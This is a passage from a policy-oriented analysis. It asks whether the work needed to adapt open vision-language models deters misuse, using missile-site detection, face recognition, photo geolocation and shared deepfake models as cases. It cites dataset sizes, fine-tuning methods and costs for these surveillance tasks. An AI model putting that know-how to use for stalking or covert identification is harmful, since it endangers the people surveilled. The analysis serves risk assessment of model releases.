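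A more serious problem is that the scoring depends on word choice. An output of "circular pads joined by a road" would describe the site correctly but count as a miss. Training taught the model to use three particular words in the right places, but the results don't show how much it also improved the model's ability to recognise the sites visually.

### What a score of zero means

The same test included three open models that other researchers had specialised for satellite images. GeoChat and RS-LLaVA flagged none of the 203 military images. LHRS-Bot raised no false alarms and flagged 40.4% of the military images, more than the closed general models GPT-4o (32.0%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (33.0%).

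The two zeros are weak support for premise 1 of the argument from effort, that the released model does the prohibited task badly. Köksal and Alatan suggest that the two models scored zero because their developers had focused on residential areas. That could mean the models can't recognise a missile site, or only that they seldom use military words. Nobody asked the models directly whether an image showed a missile site, which would have taken an afternoon and might have given a very different result.

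LHRS-Bot's result is harder to dismiss because it named military sites unprompted in two images out of five. Its developers trained it partly on geographic information contributed by volunteers. Volunteer maps often mark military land, so the model may have learned about military sites without anyone intending it. A developer therefore can't assume that a specialised model lacks a forbidden skill just because nobody set out to teach it.

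Köksal and Alatan didn't build on any of these three models because each has seven billion parameters, and they wanted one small enough to run on modest hardware in the field. There was probably no small specialist model to start from, since *TinyRS-R1* (Köksal, 2025) presents a later two-billion-parameter model as the first of its size for satellite images.

Starting from a general model is also normal practice. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers who change a model's design usually have to train it from scratch, and often lose the general abilities that made such models attractive.

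The release of GeoChat or RS-LLaVA did not help the researchers with this task. If others would also start from a general model, releasing a specialised satellite model adds little risk as long as general ones are freely available. Specialised models may still be good starting points. LHRS-Bot began with more than twice the recall of the untrained Qwen model, and nobody has reported how well it performs after training on 301 images.

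### Asking a direct question instead of training

Köksal and Alatan emphasise that their small model beat Qwen2-VL-72B, which has 36 times as many parameters and a recall of only 7.4%. That figure follows from how they built the test. They first asked the larger model to caption their military images. They put most of the images it recognised into the training set, and made up the test from 15 others it recognised and 188 it missed. Its recall was therefore bound to be 15 out of 203, or 7.4%.

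The selection probably also lowered the other models' scores, because images that one model misses tend to be hard for others. The untrained two-billion-parameter model still flagged 34 of the 188 images that the larger model in its family had missed.

A separate experiment gives a better idea of what the large model could do. Köksal and Alatan ran it on all 318 military images using three kinds of prompt, without training it.

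| Prompt given to Qwen2-VL-72B | Military images recognised (of 318) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open request to explain the image | 101 | 31.8% |
| Multiple-choice question about the area's purpose | 219 | 68.9% |
| Yes-or-no question about whether it is military | 245 | 77.0% |

Switching to a yes-or-no question raised the number of hits from 101 to 245 of the 318 images, or 77.0%. That isn't directly comparable with the trained model's 80.8%, because the 318 include the easy images. But even if the model recognised all 101 of its earlier hits again, it also recognised at least 144 of the other 217, or 66%. The best trained version of the small model recognised 149 of its 188 hard images, or 79%, so changing the question alone achieved much of the gain from training.

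Köksal and Alatan regard the open request as the fairer test, because a direct question gives the model a strong hint. That is reasonable for comparing how well models describe unfamiliar scenes, but someone looking for missile sites would have no reason to withhold the hint. To assess misuse, a developer should test the model with the most helpful prompt a user could write.

This also makes it hard to say how much the training achieved. Köksal and Alatan don't report how the untrained small model did when prompted directly. If it would have recognised half of the sites, the training added about 30 points of recall rather than 60.

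The yes-or-no result doesn't show whether the model can tell military sites from other places. All 318 images showed military sites, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Köksal and Alatan give no false-alarm figure for this prompt, but false alarms can be common. When Cavasin and colleagues asked InstructBLIP yes-or-no questions about crime footage, it wrongly flagged 82% of the irrelevant frames.

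Later evidence on the same model is mixed. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 VLMs without further training on 10,738 military satellite images, mostly with multiple-choice questions. One set mixed questions about facilities that were in the picture with questions about facilities that weren't. Qwen2-VL-72B got 93.7% of these right, so it doesn't simply answer yes to everything. On a separate set of questions about whether a particular object was present, it got only 64.1% right.

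Neither figure measures the false-alarm rate on ordinary civilian land, because the collection contains only military images. On questions such as whether a facility was civilian, military or dual-use, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Vision scored 96.8%, while OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.4 scored 30.3%. The most likely explanation is that the small model tends to answer "military", which is nearly always right here but would be nearly always wrong elsewhere.

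Even so, Lai and colleagues show that premise 1 has weakened since Köksal and Alatan's work. When classifying military sites into six kinds, such as ports, radar facilities and launch sites, the open Qwen3-VL-32B was correct 80.5% of the time, about as often as the best closed models. The two-billion-parameter model of the same generation was correct 41.6% of the time. Across all tasks, the best open model averaged 69.6% and the best closed one 71.4%. A user who can run a larger model may therefore need to do less training than Köksal and Alatan did, or none.

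### How many alerts would be right

Köksal and Alatan report a "precision" of 98% for their best model. Precision normally means the share of alerts that are correct, but they use the word for the share of civilian images that the model did not flag. The two figures can differ greatly when the thing sought is rare.

Let r be the share of scenes that contain a missile site, h the chance that the model flags such a scene, and f the chance that it flags any other scene. Then

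share of alerts that are right = r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

In the test, two-thirds of the images showed missile sites. Suppose instead that a user searches 100,000 scenes and that 1 in 1,000 contains a missile site. At the test rates (h = 0.808, f = 0.02), the search would produce the following results.

| | Scenes | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Missile site | 100 | 81 |
| No missile site | 99,900 | 1,998 |
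| Total | 100,000 | 2,079 |

Only 81 of the 2,079 alerts would be right, or about 4%. The model would also miss 19 of the 100 sites.

Even the 4% is very uncertain, because f was estimated from two false alarms in 100 images. That result is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, so the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from about 1 in 4 to 1 in 90. For the large model with the yes-or-no question, f is unknown. If it were 10%, fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be correct.

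For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Showing with reasonable confidence that a model is that good would require testing it on about 3,700 civilian images without a single false alarm. This would have taken little extra effort, because Köksal and Alatan had already downloaded thousands of civilian images, 100 of which they used in the test.

The kind of civilian image matters as much as the number. The researchers' civilian images came from in and around cities, while missile sites are often in remote places, so the model may have learned partly to tell remote land from built-up land. The researchers note that it can mistake industrial plants and circular fields for missile sites. A search of open country could produce many more false alarms than the test did.

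### From a list of alerts to a working system

A system that acted on its own alerts would be useless if 96% of them were wrong. Marcum and colleagues found that a person who only wants to know where to look can tolerate far less accurate alerts. Their detector, a network with no language ability, was trained on 94 images of missile sites, about as many as Köksal and Alatan used. In testing, it recognised 94.5% of sites and raised false alarms on 1.6% of other images.

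They then ran it over about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China, where they knew of 16 sites by the end of the study. A program grouped neighbouring alerts and dropped isolated ones, which left 2,079 candidates, by coincidence the same number as in the example above. Fifteen were real, so more than 99% were false alarms. The four beginners checked this list in 42 minutes. More experienced students who searched the same area without the detector needed about 57 hours and were no more accurate.

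The false-alarm rate from testing was also a poor guide to the real search. Marcum and colleagues cut the search area into small overlapping squares, and the detector flagged only about 0.05% of them, roughly a thirtieth of the rate in testing. Their test images of empty land came from within a few kilometres of missile sites, and may have been harder than average to classify. Testing overestimated false alarms in this case, but it could easily underestimate them for a model tested mainly on cities.

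How much work it takes to turn a model with a good benchmark score into a usable system depends on what the user wants. For a shortlist that people will check, the best version of MilChat may already be close, and most of the remaining work is deployment. The user needs recent images of the whole area at a suitable resolution. Marcum and colleagues got theirs through a foundation run by the imagery company DigitalGlobe, and say the study would not have been possible otherwise. They still had to leave out about 5% of the land because the images were too coarse. Running MilChat over such an area would also take more computing than running their detector did, because MilChat has about forty times as many weights and writes out its reasoning for each image.

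An automatic system is much further away. It would have to mark the site's location in the image, which the best of the 43 models tested by Lai and colleagues did correctly only 49.9% of the time. Most open models scored close to zero, though some of those scores may be due to the format of the answers. Many models also became less accurate when the researchers added noise or covered part of the picture, and the researchers judged current models "insufficiently robust for real-world use". MilChat has similar trouble with camouflage, dense vegetation and poor resolution.

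Military users want to know whether a missile site is active, but Marcum and colleagues explain that a single image often can't show this because modern missiles are mobile. The gain from finding sites may also be modest, because 14 of their 16 sites were already on a public list. The detector-assisted search found the other two, but students working without the detector had found them too.

Köksal and Alatan (2026), in *SAMChat*, published the training images, the test images and four trained versions of the model. Anyone who downloads these files no longer has to collect and label the data or train the model. The remaining work is to obtain images of the area and check the alerts.

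## Faces and places, where the data already exist

Köksal and Alatan had to collect their own images of missile sites before training a model. Someone who wants a model to recognise people, or to work out where a photograph was taken, can skip that step because researchers published millions of suitable images years ago. Developers list both as forbidden uses, so they are a good test of how much of the effort lies in the data.

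### Recognising faces with a general model

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides a face-recognition system's work into two phases. In enrolment, an encoder turns a photograph of each known person into a list of numbers, which the system stores in a gallery under that person's name. In recognition, the encoder does the same to a new photograph, and the system finds the most similar list in the gallery.

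Training teaches the encoder to produce similar lists of numbers for two photographs of the same person and different lists for photographs of two people. The gallery can include people who weren't in the training set, and adding one takes a single photograph and no further training. A model that can't name celebrities, like the one Zellers and colleagues tested, may therefore still have an encoder that tells faces apart.

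CLIP's encoder could match faces fairly well as released. Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, took 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities and found the nearest other photograph to each one. With the best CLIP model, the nearest photograph showed the same person 80.95% of the time, compared with 87.61% for a free face-recognition package. Larger CLIP models did slightly worse. CLIP's training data probably included many of these celebrities, so it might be less accurate for people who weren't in that data.

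Bhat and Jain also tried a ready-made gallery, a public search index of LAION-5B, which holds 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. They searched it with 1,000 of the celebrity photographs, and 728 returned at least three images close enough to count as the same person. They judged matches by distance alone, and some of the results may have been copies of the same picture.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues adapted CLIP to faces even earlier, in 2021, the year of its release. For *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, they fine-tuned it on two public face datasets, at a time when they knew of no face-recognition system built on it. They wanted to test tools that subtly alter photographs before people post them, so that face-recognition models learn the wrong features. One of these tools, LowKey, came out in the same month as CLIP and failed against the fine-tuned model.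 People can't alter a photograph after a stranger has copied it, so the protection has to work against every later model too. By November 2026, *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) described the use of LoRA on face encoders as no longer novel.

### How many faces it takes

*FRoundation* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much data is needed to adapt a model to recognise faces. The study used LoRA to adapt CLIP and DINOv2, an image encoder trained on images without text, and compared both with a small model trained on faces from scratch. The smallest training set held 82,425 photographs of 1,000 people.

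The first score below is the average accuracy on five tests of judging whether two photographs show the same person, where guessing gets 50%. The second, from a harder test, is the share of genuine matches the model accepted when it could wrongly accept only one non-match in 10,000.

| Model | People in the training set | Accuracy on five tests (%) | Genuine matches found, strict test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
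| CLIP | None | 82.6 | 32.4 |
| CLIP | 1,000 | 90.8 | 51.0 |
| CLIP | 10,000 | 92.1 | 67.5 |
| DINOv2 | None | 64.7 | 7.4 |
| DINOv2 | 1,000 | 87.1 | 51.3 |
| DINOv2 | 10,000 | 90.9 | 69.5 |
| From scratch | 1,000 | 70.0 | 1.1 |
| From scratch | 10,000 | 88.6 | 36.8 |
| From scratch | 85,000 | 96.2 | 94.5 |

Starting from a general model helps enormously when the training data covers 1,000 people, but with 85,000 people, a small model trained from scratch does very well. Public face datasets are far larger than that. Kim and colleagues trace their growth from half a million images of 10,000 people in 2014 to 42 million images of two million people in 2021. So adapting a general model to faces isn't very hard, but someone with that much data doesn't need the general model.

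DINOv2 is also close to a test of data filtering on images. Its developers had blurred identifiable faces in the training pictures, which probably explains why it started so far behind CLIP. After training on 1,000 people, it was within four points of CLIP on the easier tests and level with it on the strict one. The two models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blurring. Still, blurring seems to have removed a skill that training on a modest public dataset could restore.

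### Searching for one person among a million

The strict test matters because errors grow with the size of the gallery:

expected false matches = people in the gallery × false match rate

At a false match rate of 0.01%, a search among a million people would wrongly match about 100 of them. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested models at this rate, without further training, on 250,000 photographs of 50,000 people. Openly available models made for face recognition found about 99% of the genuine matches, while the best general model found 50.2% and CLIP found 30.9%. Premise 1 of the argument from effort, that the released model does the task badly, therefore holds for searches on this scale.

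Premise 2, that doing better takes new data and training, is only half true, because the data needn't be new or even show real people. *IJCB-AFMFR 2026* (Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to adapt CLIP using only computer-generated faces. The organisers supplied up to three million images of 35,000 invented people. The winning entry raised average accuracy on the five easier tests from 86.4% to 95.5%. On the harder test, with one false match allowed in 100,000, it found 87.4% of genuine matches, up from 25.2%. At that rate, a search among a million people would return about ten false matches.

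Artificial faces weaken one of the few remaining controls on face data. Two large collections, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, were withdrawn because the people in the photographs hadn't consented. But when the contest organisers trained their baseline on half a million artificial faces, it did slightly better than when they trained it on the same number of real ones. The image generator presumably learned from real faces, so the consent problem remains.

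The contest also shows that adapting a model can be hard even when the data are free. Only four of the 28 registered teams submitted a working model, which the organisers put down partly to the programming and computing involved. Two of the eight entries scored almost exactly the same as plain CLIP. The teams behind them did much better with their other entries, so the likely cause is a technical slip, such as exporting the wrong weights. A newcomer could easily make the same mistake, but a simple test would reveal it. The computing wasn't prohibitive, since the second-placed team in the track with the most data used eight graphics cards of a kind sold for gaming.

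Models can also recognise people from their whole bodies. Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space*, trained CLIP on faces, whole bodies and ordinary objects together. On a hard test with distant cameras and changes of clothes, the share of genuine matches it found rose from 12.1% to 82.8%, with one false match allowed in 1,000. A dedicated model found 84.1%. The adapted CLIP also got slightly better at recognising objects. A developer who blurs faces in the training data to prevent identification should therefore test whole-body recognition as well.

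### A chatbot that writes the labels

Describing a face is a different task from identifying a person, because a description like "a man of about forty with a narrow jaw" fits many men, and identification requires picking out one. Someone adapting a VLM to describe faces needs text about each photograph, which used to mean paying people to write it.

In *FaceLLM*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) had ChatGPT write it instead. They started with 10,954 photographs from FairFace, the collection that Radford and colleagues had used to sort faces by race. Its creators had already labelled each face by age, gender and ethnicity. ChatGPT received these labels with each photograph and wrote eight answers about it, on matters such as expression, skin texture and the shape of the face. This produced 87,632 question-and-answer pairs. At two minutes each, a person would need about 2,900 hours to write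 them, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

The researchers then used LoRA to train InternVL3, an open VLM, on the result. The eight-billion-parameter version improved only slightly, from 55.6% to 56.1% on a broad test of face-related questions and from 62.0% to 62.5% on the questions about recognising people, where dedicated models scored 81.9%. The smallest version lost ten points on text-only questions about face-analysis software, which the training hadn't covered.

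Machine-written labels can therefore be very cheap without teaching a model much. InternVL3 could already describe faces, so more descriptions added little. ChatGPT also worked from facts that people had supplied, as GPT-4.1 did when it explained weld defects for Rao. ChatGPT could expand "female, 30 to 39" into a paragraph, but it couldn't supply a stranger's name.

According to Kim and colleagues, the makers of large face datasets collect pictures from the web, often by searching for celebrities, and use a program to group the results by similarity. The resulting name labels contain mistakes, but the models trained on them work very well. Neither task needs much labelling by hand, though the two get their labels in different ways.

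A VLM's fluent description of faces can also be mistaken for identification. Sony and colleagues showed GPT-4o 50 pairs of photographs of different people that a face-recognition model had wrongly matched. When told that the match was correct and asked to explain it, GPT-4o gave a correct response for only six pairs. When asked only whether the two photographs showed the same person, it was right about all 50. A test of whether a VLM can identify people should therefore use the neutral question and score the decision, not the explanation.

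### The geolocation model that its makers withheld

Photographs of places are even easier to label, because many cameras and phones record the coordinates automatically. A collection of such photographs is already a training set for geolocation, the task of working out where a picture was taken.

*PIGEON* (2023), by Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford, presents two geolocation models built this way. The Decoder's *This AI knows where you took which photo* gives the main results. The first model, also called PIGEON, was trained on more than 500,000 Google Street View images. Given four views of one spot, it identified the right country 92% of the time, and its guess was within about 40 kilometres more than 40% of the time. It won six matches in a row against one of the best players of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game. The second model, PIGEOTTO, was trained on four million Flickr and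 Wikipedia images and needed only one ordinary photograph.

Haas and colleagues released their code but kept the weights private because of the risk of misuse. They considered street-level guesses unreliable at the time but worried about what more precise systems would allow.

Haas had made a different choice a few months earlier. In January 2023 he uploaded the weights of StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP specialised for recognising places, to Hugging Face (*StreetCLIP*, 2023). The model card calls attempts to locate users' private images "out-of-scope and discouraged". The licence forbids commercial use, but that would not cover a stalker's personal use. The developers also deliberately left social media images and pictures of identifiable people out of the training data. That might make the model worse at locating holiday snaps, but anyone could fine-tune it on public photographs of the kinds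 left out.

There are plenty of public image datasets for geolocation. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) describes new geolocation models built entirely on established public collections. One of these is OpenStreetView-5M, which Astruc and colleagues (2024) assembled from crowd-sourced street images so that researchers could train and compare such models.

Other researchers also weighed the risk differently. *GeoLocSFT* (2025), which describes fine-tuning general VLMs for geolocation, marks the safeguards question in its checklist as not applicable, on the grounds that geolocation methods lack the high misuse risk of generative models or sensitive datasets. Withholding a model protects the public only as long as every other team capable of building one also withholds theirs.

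### What general models can do with a photograph

General VLMs learned to locate photographs without specific training for the task. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies, the first from 2024, in which such models matched or beat PIGEON and another specialised system.

How well VLMs geolocate a photograph depends heavily on what it shows. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 VLMs on four datasets. The table shows results for five of the models on three of the datasets. For street scenes, the target is to guess within 100 kilometres of the true location, instead of within one kilometre.

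| Model | Weights | Photos like those on social media, within 1 km (%) | Flickr photos, within 1 km (%) | Street scenes, within 100 km (%) | No usable answer, all datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 61.0 | 19.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 50.0 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| o3 | Closed | 37.0 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 36.0 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
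| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 9.0 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

The 61% is the best closed model's score on the easiest dataset, where about 85% of the images contain text, such as a shop sign. Every score on that dataset is a whole number, so unless the researchers rounded only that column, they probably used about 100 of its 1,000 images, which would give a margin of error of about ten points. On ordinary street scenes, the same model guessed within 100 kilometres of the true location only about one time in nine.

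The relevant score for open weights is 36%, which is still worrying because people post many photographs and a stalker may need only one good guess. The seven-billion-parameter version, which is closer in size to most specialised VLMs, scored only 9%.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average accuracy at naming the right city (41.3%), even though it gave no usable answer a third of the time and the researchers counted these cases as failures. Google's open Gemma models scored almost zero because they consistently failed to predict the location directly. It is also unclear whether the satellite models that scored zero on missile sites lacked the skill.

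All of these models are now well over a year old, so the figures are probably too low for current ones. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can infer from visual content alone where ordinary pictures were taken. The pictures had their metadata removed and included no famous landmarks or obvious giveaways.

Whether a model should say where a photograph was taken depends on the photograph. Most people would let it locate a casino in Las Vegas but might object if it located a protest. Yang and colleagues had people judge, for each of 1,200 photographs, whether a model should give the exact place, only the city or country, or nothing. They then asked 14 VLMs where each photograph was taken. The best model gave the appropriate level of detail only 49.7% of the time, and GPT-5 gave too much detail in 47.6% of cases.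 These figures measure how precise the answers were, not whether they were correct.

The closed models were often better at recognising the appropriate level than at keeping to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right level for 66.6% of the photographs in a multiple-choice question, but only 47.5% of its free-form answers kept to it. Better training could presumably close some of that gap, at least in closed models.

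### Did withholding PIGEON buy time?

Withholding PIGEON's weights probably delayed misuse by about a year among people who could run a model but not train one. The model appeared in July 2023, and general VLMs were matching specialised systems in 2024. By April 2025, people could locate photographs without downloading a model, and Yang and colleagues note that asking OpenAI's newest models to do it had become a viral trend.

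The delay may have been longer for street scenes. In 2023, PIGEON guessed within 40 kilometres of the correct location more than 40% of the time, while two years later GPT-4.1 guessed within 100 kilometres only 11.6% of the time. The tests differed a lot, though, because PIGEON received four views of each place and had trained on the same kind of image. A company's chatbot also isn't a perfect substitute for private weights, since the company can keep records and refuse requests.

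Withholding did much less to stop a team that could train models, because the code and large collections of photographs with coordinates were public. In August 2024, *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* presented ETHAN, a VLM fine-tuned to look for clues and reason from them as human experts do. The paper reported that ETHAN beat other models and human competitors.

Even so, the decision seems reasonable, because it was the only one that Haas and colleagues could have reversed. But they could not keep the ability scarce, because it depended on data that everybody had.

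### When to count on the effort

To judge how hard a prohibited use would be, a developer should first look for published examples of the task with correct answers. If there are thousands, as there are for faces and places, the work will slow down but not stop anyone who can fine-tune a model, even if the released version performs badly. If there are none, the developer should ask how hard they would be to make. Two researchers made their own for missile sites. The work is a barrier only if the examples are both unpublished and hard to produce, either because they are rare or secret or because, as with the dangerous biology data, producing them requires experts.

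A good general model can be adapted with few examples. Labelled data are fairly scarce for detecting morphs, which blend two people's faces into one picture, and for detecting masks and other attempts to fool a face-recognition system. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) recommends LoRA for such cases and tests it on 30 general models. Developers are unlikely to want to prevent fraud detection, but the same method would help someone with a small dataset adapt a model for a prohibited use.

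The argument from effort is stronger for recognising people from three-dimensional scans of their faces. People often post photographs of themselves, but very few post scans, so nobody can collect millions of scans from the web. Kim and colleagues explain that researchers usually make scans in laboratories, with special equipment and each person's consent, and that the collections are too small to train the large networks that work well on photographs. Anyone adapting a model to this task would have to find people and scan them. A developer who forbade this use could reasonably expect the work to put most people off, at least until somebody published a large collection of scans.

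## Who would do the work, how often, and what they could use instead

The same work can stop one actor and barely inconvenience another. A stalker is unlikely to scan strangers' faces, but a government that photographs everyone who applies for an identity card could add a scanner to the appointment. So judging premise 3 of the argument from effort (the work takes more than the actors of concern will put in) or premise 4 (they have no easier route) requires naming the actors and looking at what else they could use.

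### Marginal risk

If a burglar uses an open VLM to find empty houses in street photographs, the release of that model may have contributed to the crime. But if a free chatbot would have done the job equally well, the burglary would probably have happened anyway. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

marginal risk = risk of misuse with the release − risk of misuse without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst first names the misuse and the people who might attempt it, including their resources. In the second and third steps, the analyst describes the risk that already exists without open models and the defences that already exist. The fourth step is to present evidence that open models add to the risk, and the fifth is to assess how easily society could defend itself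 against the added risk. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this test and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies covered scams, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning and two kinds of sexual imagery, but not surveillance.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They made that judgment in early 2024, before open models could exploit most of the real flaws in a test like Moonshot's, so the analysis would need redoing today. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but someone can fine-tune an open model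 on a particular person and share it, and non-experts can then easily use it.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted the same definition. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* also concludes that open models increase the marginal risk of abusive sexual imagery, partly because creators need only a set of images to fine-tune an existing model, rather than having to build one. The agency is less worried about political deepfakes, since closed models can produce them too. It reports that researchers disagree about disinformation, with some thinking that false stories were always easy to write and that the hard part is getting people to see them.

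In surveillance, too, a better model adds little risk if the person misusing it lacks something else they need, such as cameras in the right places or recent satellite images.

### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each new model is compared only with what is already available, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each new open model makes a forbidden task 10% cheaper than the best existing alternative. The hypothetical surveillance project, which cost $47,200, would cost about $31,000 after four releases and $27,900 after five. The fifth release looks harmless because it saves a misuser only about $3,100, but it lets a novice with $30,000 afford the project.

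The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It recommends setting a tolerable level of risk, then measuring each addition against it. In the example, developers might agree that no release should bring the cost below $30,000. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to check periodically whether the accumulated gains have changed what they can safely release.

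A fixed limit works less well once one developer has published a model that exceeds it, because the next developer achieves little by withholding its own. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one developer can prevent, but a developer who quotes only that figure leaves out how much danger the public is in.

The 2025 report adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient to AI-related harms are effective. One defence against surveillance is to alter photographs before posting them, but the tools for doing that failed against CLIP within months.

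### Four actors and their alternatives

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, that nobody can reliably interpret a misuse test that doesn't specify the adversary. In Zhang's example, two developers who assume different adversaries may both report a small marginal risk while measuring it from different baselines. Zhang's proposed taxonomy describes an adversary by six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million.

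Zhang designed the tiers for weapons and cyberattacks. The table uses the money tiers for four actors who might misuse a VLM, but each actor's placement is a rough judgement.

| Actor | Budget | Skill | Access to data | Exposure to the law | Likely cheapest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone stalker | Under $1,000 | Uses ready-made tools | The target's posts, public datasets | Criminal law, if anyone finds out | A general chatbot or a face-search website |
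| Criminal group | $1,000 to $1 million | Can modify models or hire someone who can | Public and stolen data | Has already accepted the risk | A general open VLM, or a model somebody else has adapted |
| Company | $50,000 to over $10 million | Employs or hires engineers | Its own cameras and records | High, since it has assets and a reputation | A commercial product, or a VLM if no product exists |
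| State agency | Over $10 million | Engineers and contractors | Identity registers, police footage, satellite images | Varies by country; may have legal authority | A dedicated system, or an open VLM if it can't buy one |

A **lone stalker** could not afford the invented project, which would cost $21,200 even with a free dataset. Premise 3 therefore holds, but it offers the victim little protection. The stalker can ask a general model where a photograph was taken. Identifying the person in it requires a large gallery of named faces more than a better model. Fine-tuning a VLM doesn't produce that gallery, but face-search websites already have one.

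An open model offers a stalker privacy because no company sees the questions. A general open VLM offers the same privacy, so a specialised one adds to the risk only if it is noticeably better at the task.

A **criminal group** cares about volume. It might want to sort thousands of stolen photographs to find those showing identity documents or expensive watches. A general VLM can probably do that without training, so effort is hardly an obstacle. If a task did need training, the group would compare the cost with the expected takings, and $47,200 isn't much for a scheme that earns ten times as much. It could also recover the money by selling the adapted model. Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women and required no skill from its users.

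A company can usually buy what it wants, but adapting a model makes sense for an unusual task that no supplier covers, such as spotting which warehouse workers stop to talk to a union organiser. Radford and colleagues warned about niche surveillance of this kind when they released CLIP. The company already has the footage, and a few dozen labelled images might be enough if the task turned out to be as easy as sorting weld defects. Adaptation would then be easy and there would be no product to buy instead, so the company's main reason not to go ahead would be the law.

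A **state agency** with a large budget has the least need of a published model, since it can commission its own system and give it data that nobody else has. It may still use one, though. The Chinese military researchers who built ChatBIT started from a free Llama model, even though they worked for one of the best-funded armed forces in the world. A poorer state has more to gain, because the open model may be the only one it can get.

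For all four actors, a specialised VLM is the easiest starting point only if it is better at the prohibited task than a general VLM and no dedicated tool is better still. This is most likely when the prohibited task closely resembles the permitted one. A model trained to count cars in aerial images has an advantage in counting cars outside a mosque, but not in recognising faces.

This is a problem for the argument from effort. The specialised model helps a misuser most when the forbidden task is close to the permitted one, which is also when adapting it takes the least work. When the tasks are far apart, adapting it takes a lot of work, but the misuser would probably have started from something else. Effort matters most for tasks in between, where the specialised model has a real head start but still needs expensive data. The satellite model LHRS-Bot may be an example, since before any adaptation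 it recognised missile sites much better than a general model but still missed more than half of them.

### Paying for the work once

The four actors don't each have to do the work. If adapting a model costs F, running it costs each user c, and N people use the result, then

average cost per user = F / N + c

The invented project cost $39,200 up to the end of testing and another $8,000 to connect to cameras and keep running. Someone who only wants to try the model on a few photographs at home might spend $20 on electricity and storage.

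| People who use the result (N) | Average cost, photographs at home (c = $20) | Average cost, camera system (c = $8,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39,220 | $47,200 |
| 10 | $3,940 | $11,920 |
| 100 | $412 | $8,392 |
| 1,000 | $59 | $8,039 |

Sharing almost eliminates the cost for the person at home. The operator of a camera system also saves a lot, but still pays at least $8,000. So a release that looks safe because adaptation is expensive is least safe against people who want to misuse it on a small scale, such as a stalker with one victim.

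The average also understates the problem. Unless the person who adapted the model charges for it, everyone else pays only c.

Many people have adapted open image generators and shared the results for free. Image generators are not VLMs, but people adapt them in the same way, usually with LoRA. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports on versions altered to depict real people, including 34,439 tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing such models. Users had downloaded those 14.9 million times by the end of 2024, an average of about 430 times each.

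Only 2,804 people uploaded these models. Half of them shared just one model, and one user shared 975. There were more than 5,000 downloads per uploader, although one person may account for many of those. Tips came to roughly $1,500 in total, or about four cents per model, so the uploaders didn't do it for the tips.

According to the descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues collected, making one of these models takes as few as 20 images of the person, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a home computer can have. Some of the most popular models used around 200 images. Zhang ranks anyone who can fine-tune a model as "Expert", the fourth of five skill tiers, but people can now do this by following a video tutorial, without the understanding that the label implies.

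The 20 images are enough because the generator can already draw people and only has to learn one more face. Rao's weld inspector needed about as many images, probably for a similar reason. In both cases, nearly all of the ability came from the original developer's training.

Not all the subjects were famous; at least one was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of about 2,000 models studied more closely, 96% depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues judged the models by their names, tags and descriptions and chose not to generate images, so the figures show how many people made and downloaded such models, but not how well the models worked.

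Deepfake models are an imperfect comparison for VLMs. A deepfake model usually depicts one person, so somebody has to make a new one for each victim, whereas a VLM adapted to match faces would work on anybody, so one upload could serve every user. But images of celebrities have a huge audience, and far fewer people want to find missile sites. N might be in the dozens for many forbidden uses of a specialised VLM, though it would still include anyone who wanted the files that Köksal and Alatan put online.

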